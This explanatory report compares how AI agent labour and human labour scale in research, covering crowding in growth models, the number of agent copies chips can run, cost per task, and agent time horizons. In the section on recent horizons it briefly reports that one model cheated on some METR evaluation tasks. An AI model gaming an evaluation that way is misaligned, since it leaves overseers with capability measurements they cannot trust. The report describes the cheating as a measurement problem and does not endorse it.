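# How AI labour scales compared with human labour in research and problem-solving

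## Why twice as many researchers do not make twice the progress

Research labour is the work of finding new knowledge, such as a proof, a drug or a denser computer chip. Economists have long studied how research output changes with the number of people doing the work, because long-run growth in living standards depends on this relationship. Until recently only people did research, but AI systems now do it too, and a company that has one such system can run many copies of it. This raises the question of whether adding AI labour to a research problem produces more progress than adding human labour.

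More progress can mean completing more work in a given period, reaching a particular result sooner, or solving a problem that nobody could solve before. Adding people can improve one of these without improving the others. A hundred translators working on a hundred books complete a hundred times as much work as one translator, but no single book is finished sooner. If they divide one book by chapter, it is finished much sooner, though someone must then reconcile the different spellings of the characters' names. If the book is in a script that none of them can read, the extra ninety-nine translators probably don't help, unless one of them happens to know a related language.

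The AI worker in this comparison is an *agent*, a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. An *agent team* is several agents that work on one task and can share information. The usual unit for counting and pricing their work is the *token*, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. A *verifier* is a test or program that scores a proposed solution without human judgment. In mathematics, Lean serves as the verifier. It is a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step.

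### Two factories and two laboratories

Ordinary production scales by copying. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004), a survey of growth economics, gives the standard argument using a chip factory. A company can double its output by building a second, identical factory and supplying it with the same materials and the same kind of workers. Nobody has to invent the chip again, because a design is *nonrival*, meaning that one factory's use of it takes nothing away from another's. If output is Y = F(A, X), where A is the stock of knowledge and X is all other inputs, then doubling X alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2Y.

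One design can serve any number of factories, which helps manufacturers but also means that a second copy of the design adds nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with production on this point. A firm that doubles its inputs can at worst do the same thing twice, which still doubles its output of goods. Two research teams that do the same thing produce only one distinct result. Extra researchers therefore help only to the extent that the research has *parallelizability*, meaning that it can be split into different useful parts that several workers do at once and then combine.

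AI has made such duplication easy to observe. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes a case from July 2026. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at M.I.T., and two University of California professors, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, gave the same open problem to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which by default runs as a team of four agents. The problem was to find an efficient way, without extra assumptions, to encrypt a message so that nobody can split the encrypted version into two usable copies. Ragavan checked and redirected the system every two hours, while Ananth and Sahai ran the model inside a UCLA program for pursuing and criticising possible solutions. They submitted their papers three hours apart. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute that month, which makes the coincidence less surprising.

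A larger collision followed on November 23, when Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about which functions a computer can evaluate with a modest number of additions and multiplications, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques looked similar to him. The two efforts yielded roughly one theorem, although Anthropic's proof establishes a somewhat stronger bound. A second proof would once have been a useful check on the first, but these proofs came with Lean certificates, so it added little assurance.

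We cannot estimate from these two collisions what share of research labour is wasted, because two teams that choose different problems do not make news. But the cases do show that the waste can be nearly total, even when both teams are excellent and both succeed.

### The research production function

Growth economists compress all this into one equation, which they usually trace to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

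dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, measured in practice by some index of technology such as chip density or the productivity of a whole economy, and dA/dt is the rate at which new knowledge arrives. L is the amount of research labour at work at that moment, and δ is a constant that converts labour into discoveries. The exponent λ, called the *crowding exponent*, determines how the rate of progress responds to more labour, and the exponent φ determines how it responds to what people already know.

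Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress when λ = 1, and less than doubles it when λ is below 1. Jones attributes this shortfall to duplication, which economists also call the "stepping on toes" effect. Their usual example is a patent race, in which several firms run parallel programmes towards a prize only one can win. The table shows how much faster progress becomes for a given increase in labour, with the stock of knowledge held fixed.

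| Labour multiplied by | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 100 |

Each entry is the increase in labour raised to the power λ. In the left-hand column, where λ = 0.5, ten times the labour gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the rate of progress. To double its rate of progress, a laboratory needs four times the staff at λ = 0.5 and two and a half times at λ = 0.75.

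These figures concern work completed. The time saved on a particular advance follows from the same equation. Hold L constant and integrate from a starting level of knowledge A₀ to a target A₁. For any φ other than 1, the time needed is

T = (A₁^(1−φ) − A₀^(1−φ)) / ((1−φ) · δ · L^λ)

Labour appears only in the denominator, so ten times the labour divides the waiting time by 10^λ, whatever the value of φ. A ten-year programme shrinks to 3.2 years at λ = 0.5 and to 1.8 years at λ = 0.75. Crowding means that the faster programme uses more labour in total. At λ = 0.5, ten times the staff for 3.2 years comes to 3.2 times the researcher-years of the original programme. How much this matters depends on what a researcher-year costs.

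The equation cannot represent a problem becoming solvable for the first time. In this model, any positive amount of labour eventually reaches any level of knowledge, and extra workers only bring the date forward. Real problems do not always work this way. Ragavan had already tried the encryption problem a couple of years earlier and failed, and it is far from clear that more hours of the same effort would have solved it. Because the model represents labour as a single quantity, L, it cannot distinguish more workers from better ones, or from workers who know something different.

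The equation may also overstate how much adding researchers can speed up progress. For any fixed λ above zero, it implies that a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast, but Trammell argues that research can absorb only so much labour at any given moment.

### Crowding and harder ideas

The other exponent, φ, measures the net effect of past discoveries on the productivity of today's researchers. Past discoveries can raise productivity, which economists call standing on shoulders, but they can also lower it by using up the easy finds. Jones compares this second effect to fishing in a pond stocked with only a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. φ is positive if the first effect is larger and negative if the second is larger.

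Several influential models of the early 1990s in effect set φ to 1. In these models, the growth rate of technology rises with the number of researchers, so growth should accelerate as the research workforce grows. But Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that technology in the leading economies has advanced at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, while the number of researchers has grown greatly. Jones proposed a modified model to fit that record, with φ below 1, so that the same percentage gain takes more and more research effort as technology advances.

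*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known measurement of this effect. It treats growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by their productivity. Its leading example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since the pace of doubling has held, each researcher's productivity, measured in percentage growth, must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

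The decline in progress per researcher in chips does not measure crowding, because the workforce and the stock of knowledge grew together and either could have caused it. Crowding means that a larger workforce achieves less per person than a smaller one would on the same problems at the same time. If ideas are getting harder to find, even a workforce of constant size achieves less at a later date. Halving the number of researchers would reduce crowding immediately but leave the remaining problems just as hard.

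A little algebra shows how badly the two are entangled. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

For growth to stay constant, the numerator and the denominator must grow at the same pace. That condition determines the ratio λ/(1−φ), but not λ or φ separately. Trammell and Korinek put the ratio at about 5 for semiconductors, assuming that the industry gained nothing from research done elsewhere. A ratio of 5 is consistent with either no crowding (λ = 1 and φ = 0.8) or heavy crowding (λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9). Both cases would produce the same historical record, but if research labour suddenly rose tenfold, progress would at first be ten times as fast with no crowding and 3.2 times as fast with heavy crowding.

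This gap is a problem for anyone forecasting the effect of AI on research. Human research workforces grew gradually, and the effect of gradual growth depends on the ratio. The effect of a sudden surge of AI agents would also depend on the value of λ itself, which the growth data do not give.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the Bloom study also disputes the word "harder". It points out that chip density has doubled some 25 times since the early 1970s and is now about 32 million times as high, so one more doubling adds as much density as all the previous ones combined. It argues that we shouldn't expect this to take as few people as a doubling did in 1970. The point is fair, and it is consistent with the equation. A φ of 0.8 or 0.9 is positive, which means that past discoveries help chip designers on balance. A designer today adds far more density than a predecessor did, and only the percentage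 gain per designer has shrunk.

Across the economy as a whole, past discoveries may make new ones harder to find. Trammell and Korinek take an economy-wide ratio of about 1/3 from the Bloom study, which implies a φ of −2 if there is no crowding. At that ratio, φ would be positive only if λ were below 1/3, which would mean very severe crowding.

### Copying one researcher

Suppose a machine could copy a talented researcher, including their training and memories, any number of times. Comparing the output of n copies with that of n people hired in the ordinary way would help to isolate λ.

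AI copies have a clear advantage over extra human recruits, who tend to be less able than earlier ones because hiring draws on a limited pool of talent. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. Correcting for that decline raises the economy-wide ratio from about 1/3 to about 3/5. Some of the apparently poor return on extra human researchers is therefore due to their lower ability, a problem that copies of the best researcher avoid.

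The remaining problem is getting the copies to do different things, since they all start out having read the same papers and favouring the same idea. If they work on one problem without instructions, they may all make the same attempt, in which case λ is zero. If each works on a separate problem of equal value, n copies do n times the work, so λ is 1. The researcher is identical in both cases, so λ depends on how far the problem can be divided and how well somebody has divided it, and is not a trait of the worker, human or artificial.

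Most real cases lie in between, and λ need not be constant. If a problem has ten equally promising approaches and each worker picks one at random, n workers cover 10 · (1 − 0.9^n) different approaches on average. Going from one worker to two raises coverage from 1 to 1.9, which implies a λ of 0.93. Going from ten to twenty raises it only from 6.5 to 8.8, which implies a λ of 0.43. Ten workers assigned to different approaches would cover all ten, while ten copies that all pick the same one would cover only that one.

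*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes something close to this experiment, carried out with AI agents. One agent, the Advisor, proposed tasks, and several others, the Workers, carried them out. Their job was to improve software based on libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In one set of three runs, each with an additional 100 million tokens (some 75 million words), the controlling program did not pass the Advisor's assignments to the Workers. At one point in the first run, the Advisor had proposed three different tasks, but the three Workers, which had not received them, all wrote code for the same small job of decoding special characters. None of them improved the score. Later in that run, two Workers submitted files that were identical except for the name of one label.

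Similar overlap occurred in the other two runs. These few episodes come from three runs that all resumed from the same saved state, so they don't show how common duplication is in general. They do suggest that the fault lay in how tasks were passed to the Workers, because three different tasks were available but the Workers never received them.

Giving copies of an AI different assignments cannot produce an idea that none of them would ever have. In 1682 the economist William Petty, whom Jones quotes, reasoned that one ingenious person is more likely to be found among four million people than among four hundred. His argument is about whether a problem can be solved, and it works because people differ. Four million copies of one person would include nobody more ingenious than the original, except to the extent that chance led their attempts in different directions. Trammell similarly suggests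 that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. On this account, today's AI agents are much less varied than a human team of the same size. Trammell expects that to change because developers can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain.

The experiment also assumes that more labour means more workers. This has to be true of human labour. Each added researcher is a separate brain that exchanges thoughts slowly with the others, which is one reason for Brooks's law, the software engineers' rule that adding people to a late project makes it later. Trammell and Korinek point out that a larger investment in AI could instead go into a larger and better integrated system. The returns might then fall more slowly than they do for people, or even rise.

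## How many AI workers can run at once, how fast and at what price

In the growth equation, research labour can increase, but adding human researchers is slow. A new researcher needs about twenty years of upbringing and schooling, then several more of training in a field. Training an AI model is expensive too, but the developer does it only once. After that, each additional AI worker needs only a share of some chips, and it starts with everything the model learned in training.

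The supply of AI labour therefore grows with the supply of chips. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the number of workers a given model can supply grows tenfold in just under two years. Recent growth may have been faster, because newer chips are especially good at running agents. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew by that much, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

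### Counting the copies

Two formulas convert chips into labour:

workers at once = tokens per second the chips generate / tokens per second one worker uses

labour supplied = workers at once × speed relative to a person × hours worked

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them. An agent that runs nonstop at human speed can therefore do the work of about 4.4 employees, if the extra hours stay productive.

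*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On short requests, with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, the rack writes about 400,000 tokens per second. If each worker needs 35 tokens per second, the lowest speed Epoch expects users to accept, one rack can run about 11,400 workers at once.

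Agents rarely work on such short requests. According to Artificial Analysis, which tests models and chips, coding agents run for hundreds of turns and routinely use more than 100,000 tokens of context. The table applies the same division to all the GB200 and newer GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Workers at 35 tokens per second |
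|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The count falls fortyfold from the first row to the last because the chips must process everything the worker reads, and part of that processing grows with the square of the text's length. An agent that keeps a stored record of earlier turns can avoid repeating much of this work, so the count of 14 million could be too low for agents that reuse their records well.

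Writing speed is limited instead by how fast the chips can read from memory, because they must read the whole model for each new token. For Kimi, that is 500 gigabytes, which the rack reads in a little under a thousandth of a second. A single reading serves every worker on the rack, so a hundred workers can each write almost as fast as one could alone. But the chips must also read each worker's own stored record, which is about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. With around 110 such workers on a rack, reading their records takes as long as reading the model.

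To convert the number of AI workers into an equivalent number of human employees, we need to know how fast they work relative to people. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* measures this in two ways. The first compares an agent's output with the speed of human thought, which is about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, an agent writing 35 tokens per second works at about four times human speed. The second compares the time needed to finish a task. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 35 tokens per second, writing that many tokens takes between 48 minutes and eight hours, so the agent can be slightly faster than a person or take up to eight times as long.

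By the first measure, the 14 million workers in the last row would supply as much labour as about 260 million full-time employees. By the second, they would supply as much as only 8 to 80 million, if Kimi needs as many tokens as GPT-5. The second measure is the better guide, because a worker can write many tokens without making progress. Epoch AI combined the two measures and estimated about 7 million digital workers for OpenAI alone in 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

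*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects how many AI agents could run at once on all the chips that could be built with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. The underlying estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, is 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has some 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

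This last comparison counts hours but ignores speed and, more importantly, quality. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These totals are best read as labour available for tasks that agents can already do.

### From training chips to a "country of geniuses"

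An older argument arrives at very large numbers from the chips used in training alone. As a rule of thumb, training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6·P·D arithmetic operations, and generating one token takes about 2·P. If a cluster trained the model in T seconds, the same cluster can generate

6·P·D / (2·P·T) = 3·D / T tokens per second.

Model size cancels out because a larger model takes more computing power to run but also needed more chips to train. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, the formula gives 5.8 million tokens per second, enough for about 165,000 workers at 35 tokens per second each. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of this kind for GPT-4, in which the chips used to train it could supposedly run some 300,000 copies at ten words per second.

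The argument assumes that the developer stops using the cluster for training and that generating tokens uses the chips as efficiently as training does. Generating tokens is usually less efficient because of memory traffic. The argument also assumes a fixed amount of computation per task. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if a model performs better only by computing more for each request, each copy needs more chips and a developer can run fewer copies at once. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from this kind of extra computation, so developers may be able to run far fewer copies of the first model that can do a given research job than the formula implies.

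In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of instances matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and adds that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the model uses, may limit its speed.

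A million instances would supply the labour of 44 million full-time employees at ten times human speed, and of 440 million at a hundred times. But with a fixed supply of chips, running instances faster means running fewer of them. At Epoch's rate for human thought, a hundred times human speed is about 830 tokens per second, 24 times the rate of each worker in the table. A rack also runs fewer workers at once when they are very fast, so it produces tokens for fewer workers each time it reads the model, and its total output falls. Specialised chips ease this trade-off. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects about a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of a leading company's computing power. The projection relies mostly on such chips, along with large gains in software efficiency.

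### The price of a finished task

The price of a token is a poor guide to what AI labour costs, because models differ in how many tokens they need and how often they fail. A more useful measure is the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour's debugging cost $50 to $100 when an engineer did it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 did. If half of GPT-5's attempts fail, its cost per success doubles to between $2 and $20. Checking the attempts can cost more than that. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends fifteen minutes checking each attempt, two attempts add $50, unless a verifier can check them instead.

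AI labour may compare less well with human labour on price as tasks get longer. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses data from METR, which measures time horizons, and divides the cost for an agent to reach its 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. This gives a price for each hour of human work replaced. At the task lengths where each model was cheapest per hour, the price ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

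Those rates rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 24 times as much (roughly $240 instead of $10). o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, and it still failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, in which case the longest tasks would become possible well before they became affordable.

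These figures rest on limited evidence. Ord acknowledges that it covers only a few models and that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of an older, expensive one. The method also counts the full budget each agent was allowed to spend. Agents that succeed early leave part of it unspent, so the method overstates the cost of a typical success.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that developers pay to run a model each time it is used, but argues that the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that it is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Both points can be true, because the hardest task an agent can manage this year may be expensive while last year's hardest task becomes cheap. A laboratory could afford only a few agents for its most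 difficult problems at first, and a great many a year or two later.

How much cheaper tokens help depends on how agents fail. In *Agent Economics*, a rough model, an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's grows in proportion to it. Suppose the agent's chance of success halves with every h hours of human work that the task contains. If an attempt costs c dollars per hour of task length and a person costs w, a task of t hours costs

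c · t · 2^(t/h) for the agent and w · t for the person.

The agent is cheaper than a human on tasks shorter than t = h · log₂(w/c), where w is the human's hourly cost, c is the agent's hourly cost and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If w is $120, c is $7.50 and h is two hours, the limit is eight hours. Halving the token price raises it to ten hours and doubling h raises it to sixteen, so reliability matters more than price in this example. The model assumes that the agent starts over after every failure. If somebody can check the work each hour and have the agent repeat only the hour that failed, the agent's cost no longer grows exponentially with task length.

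More recent figures are scattered. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. That works out at $9 to $90 for each hour an agent runs, which may be more or less than an hour of human work costs. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, Apple lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, about a third of what an engineer costs at $120 an hour. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, an openly available model, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

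Wages are a less useful measure for research. A reader in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* objects to treating a task that takes twice as long as exactly twice as valuable. The objection is strongest for unsolved problems, because no number of paid hours would have produced the answer.

### What holds the numbers down

High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, is currently the tightest constraint on their supply, along with the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor manufacturing. Chipmakers could therefore make many more processors than they have memory for. Epoch AI puts high-bandwidth memory at 63% of the chips' component costs.

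Finished chips also need buildings and electricity. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The owner spends most of the money before any agents run, and so has a strong reason to keep the chips busy day and night. Li and Bye warn that construction delays could leave some of the chips in their estimate idle for a time.

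Research agents must then compete for the chips that are running. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens grows 3.4-fold a year while demand grows about tenfold, though the demand figure is much less certain. If that continues, access to the best models will become more expensive even as older capabilities get cheaper. Developers also need chips to build the next model. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models, according to Epoch AI. A company that assigns a million agents to a research problem has to divert chips from serving customers or building its next model, and the agents will need more chips for their experiments.

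## How long people and AI agents can keep working well

An agent that runs nonstop can replace 4.4 full-time employees only if its later hours are as productive as its earlier ones. People become less productive after working for long enough, and economists have a rough idea of when this happens, at least in factory work.

### Weekly hours and human output

The best-known evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. The government had suspended its limits on working hours, and many men worked 70 to 90 hours a week. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed records from one large factory, mostly from 1916. The records contain 122 weekly observations on four groups of workers, each doing a single repetitive job such as milling screw threads. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week.

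Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, a review of this research, reports that above the threshold 1% more hours went with about 0.17% more output, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. At that rate, lengthening the week from 50 to 60 hours, a 20% increase, raises output by about 3%.

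For the same weekly hours, output was also about 10% lower in weeks when people worked on Sunday. Pencavel's estimates imply that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days, in 22 fewer hours.

Few of the observations lie above 63 hours, so Pencavel concludes more cautiously that beyond 60 hours output hardly depends on hours worked. Long weeks may also have done more harm than these figures suggest, because people who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the records and those who remained were motivated by the war.

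A more recent study by Collewet and Sauermann (2017), as summarised by soon.works, found no such threshold in data on call-centre staff covering 33,123 individual working days. When the same person worked 1% longer in a day, they handled about 0.9% more calls. The two findings are compatible if the call-centre staff rarely worked long enough to reach the point where output levels off. Neither study assigned hours at random, so other differences between long and short weeks could explain part of either result.

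Both studies are based on work that produces nearly identical units, which makes them a poor guide to research. A tired machinist makes fewer fuses that day, but a tired researcher may choose the wrong experiment and lose three months. Researchers may also solve problems outside their recorded hours, such as on a walk. The 49-hour threshold therefore shouldn't be applied to a laboratory. The more general finding, that long hours eventually add very little, probably carries over, since research also depends on sustained attention.

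### What changes as an agent works

A language model does not tire in this way. Its parameters stay fixed while it works, so it computes the ten-millionth token with the same network as the first. However, the text it works from changes. This text, called the agent's *context*, is everything the model can read at a given moment, including its instructions, its earlier reasoning and the results of its tool calls. The context serves as working memory and has a maximum size.

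When the context fills up, the agent's software has to drop or summarise earlier material, and may lose a detail that matters later. Problems can start well before that, because an early mistake stays in the context and later steps build on it. A poor first idea also stays there, and an agent can spend the rest of its session making small improvements to it.

### Failure rates on longer tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how errors compound. If a task is a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole, the chances of getting through each step multiply. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, where the minutes are those a person would need. The success rate is then

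success = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the length the agent completes half the time, its 50% time horizon. An agent with T = 8 hours succeeds on 25% of 16-hour tasks. The longest tasks it completes 80% of the time are T · log₂(1/0.8), or about 2.6 hours. An agent that follows this model never wears out, because its last minute is no riskier than its first. It fails more often on long tasks only because they give it more chances to fail.

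In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. The reason was a reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton (2026), who used a formula in which the rate can change:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k = 1, this is the original model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model tested, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At these values, the failure rate after eight hours is 44% of the rate after one hour for an AI agent, and 27% for a person. The table compares the three cases, all with T = 8 hours.

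| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 16-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Length completed 80% of the time | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 22 minutes |

If a person and an agent have the same 50% horizon, the person therefore does much better on two-week tasks and somewhat worse on short ones. Hamilton found that newer AI models had lower failure rates overall, but found no clear connection between k and a model's size.

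Hamilton takes the result as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go. That may be too generous, because METR's data compare success on tasks of different lengths and do not show when in a task an agent went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves every 2 hours on half of all tasks and every 32 hours on the other half. It would complete 45% of the 8-hour tasks and 36% of the 16-hour ones. If the chance halved at the same constant rate on every task, 45% success at 8 hours would imply only 20% at 16.

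Real results do look like a mixture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from the constant-rate model, under which a 30-minute task should offer 15 times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute task. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from a 30-minute horizon to a 5-hour one is therefore a much bigger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30.

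### The latest time horizons

An agent's time horizon measures how long the tasks it can complete would take a person, not how long the agent can keep running. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon may need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 16. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could do one each.

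By early 2026 the best agents were becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

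GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that helped to produce the two encryption proofs in July, cheated on some of METR's tasks, which made its time horizon harder to measure. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

In November METR published an update that used much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

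The constant-rate model no longer looks right, but nobody knows what should replace it for tasks this long. Hamilton's formula fitted the data available in early 2026 about as well as METR's curve did. The two make similar predictions near the 50% horizon but very different ones far from it. Ord notes that the task length an agent completes 99% of the time is 20 times shorter under Hamilton's formula than under METR's curve. An agent needs that kind of reliability if nobody will check its work.

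Horizons on real work appear to be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The extrapolation comes from a general index of AI capability. Naam acknowledges the objections that this may not be the ideal measure and that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

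Even so, those two problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR times them using people who are new to the problem. Research inside a company depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and often nobody can say exactly what would count as success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task from the November update, in which AI models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard.

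### Sessions that stop improving

Open-ended research often has no fixed end point. An agent can keep looking for a faster program or a better design for as long as somebody pays for it, so the useful measure is how much each further hour or dollar improves the result.

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on four tasks, each with a verifier. In the first, from a programming contest, agents wrote a program that adds dots to a grid, with each new dot completing a rectangle. The second was a puzzle about reaching squares on a grid in as few moves as possible. The third was to make a small program run in fewer cycles on a simulated processor, and the fourth was to improve a script that trains a small language model in five minutes. Each run had a budget of $20, or $40 for the processor task, and used only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

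The study compared three ways of spending the same budget: one agent working in a single continuous session, four agents working separately, and a team of four with access to one another's solutions. The software restarted the team three times, each time deleting every agent's session history and all earlier solutions except the best one.

The agents often stalled in long sessions. On the rectangle task, the four separate agents improved their average score by only 1.2% in the second half of the budget. On the processor task, the single agents produced no new program in 532 of 763 turns, and these turns accounted for two thirds of the cost. In nearly all of them, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and ended by saying that progress had plateaued. One agent wrote at 1,710 cycles that it had reached "the practical limit of this machine configuration", but it later got down to 1,644,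 and the team with restarts got down to 1,077.

The agents' behaviour changed well before they gave up. In the rectangle task, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first restart, and its reasoning for each proposal fell from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. An agent on the processor task worked out a promising new design over several turns and corrected its mistaken reason for rejecting it, but then declined to try it because it seemed too complex and risky.

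The team with restarts had the best average result on all four tasks. Compared with the single agent, it scored 39% higher on the rectangles and 26% higher on the puzzle, its processor program needed 23% fewer cycles, and its training script was only 2% better. Because the team also shared solutions, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restarting. To isolate it, Tan and colleagues ran a second experiment in which agents that had stalled on the rectangle task each made 30 more proposals, either continuing as before or starting afresh from the best solution. The table shows the average of three runs.

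| Agents | Gain if they continue | Gain if they restart | Cost if they continue | Cost if they restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

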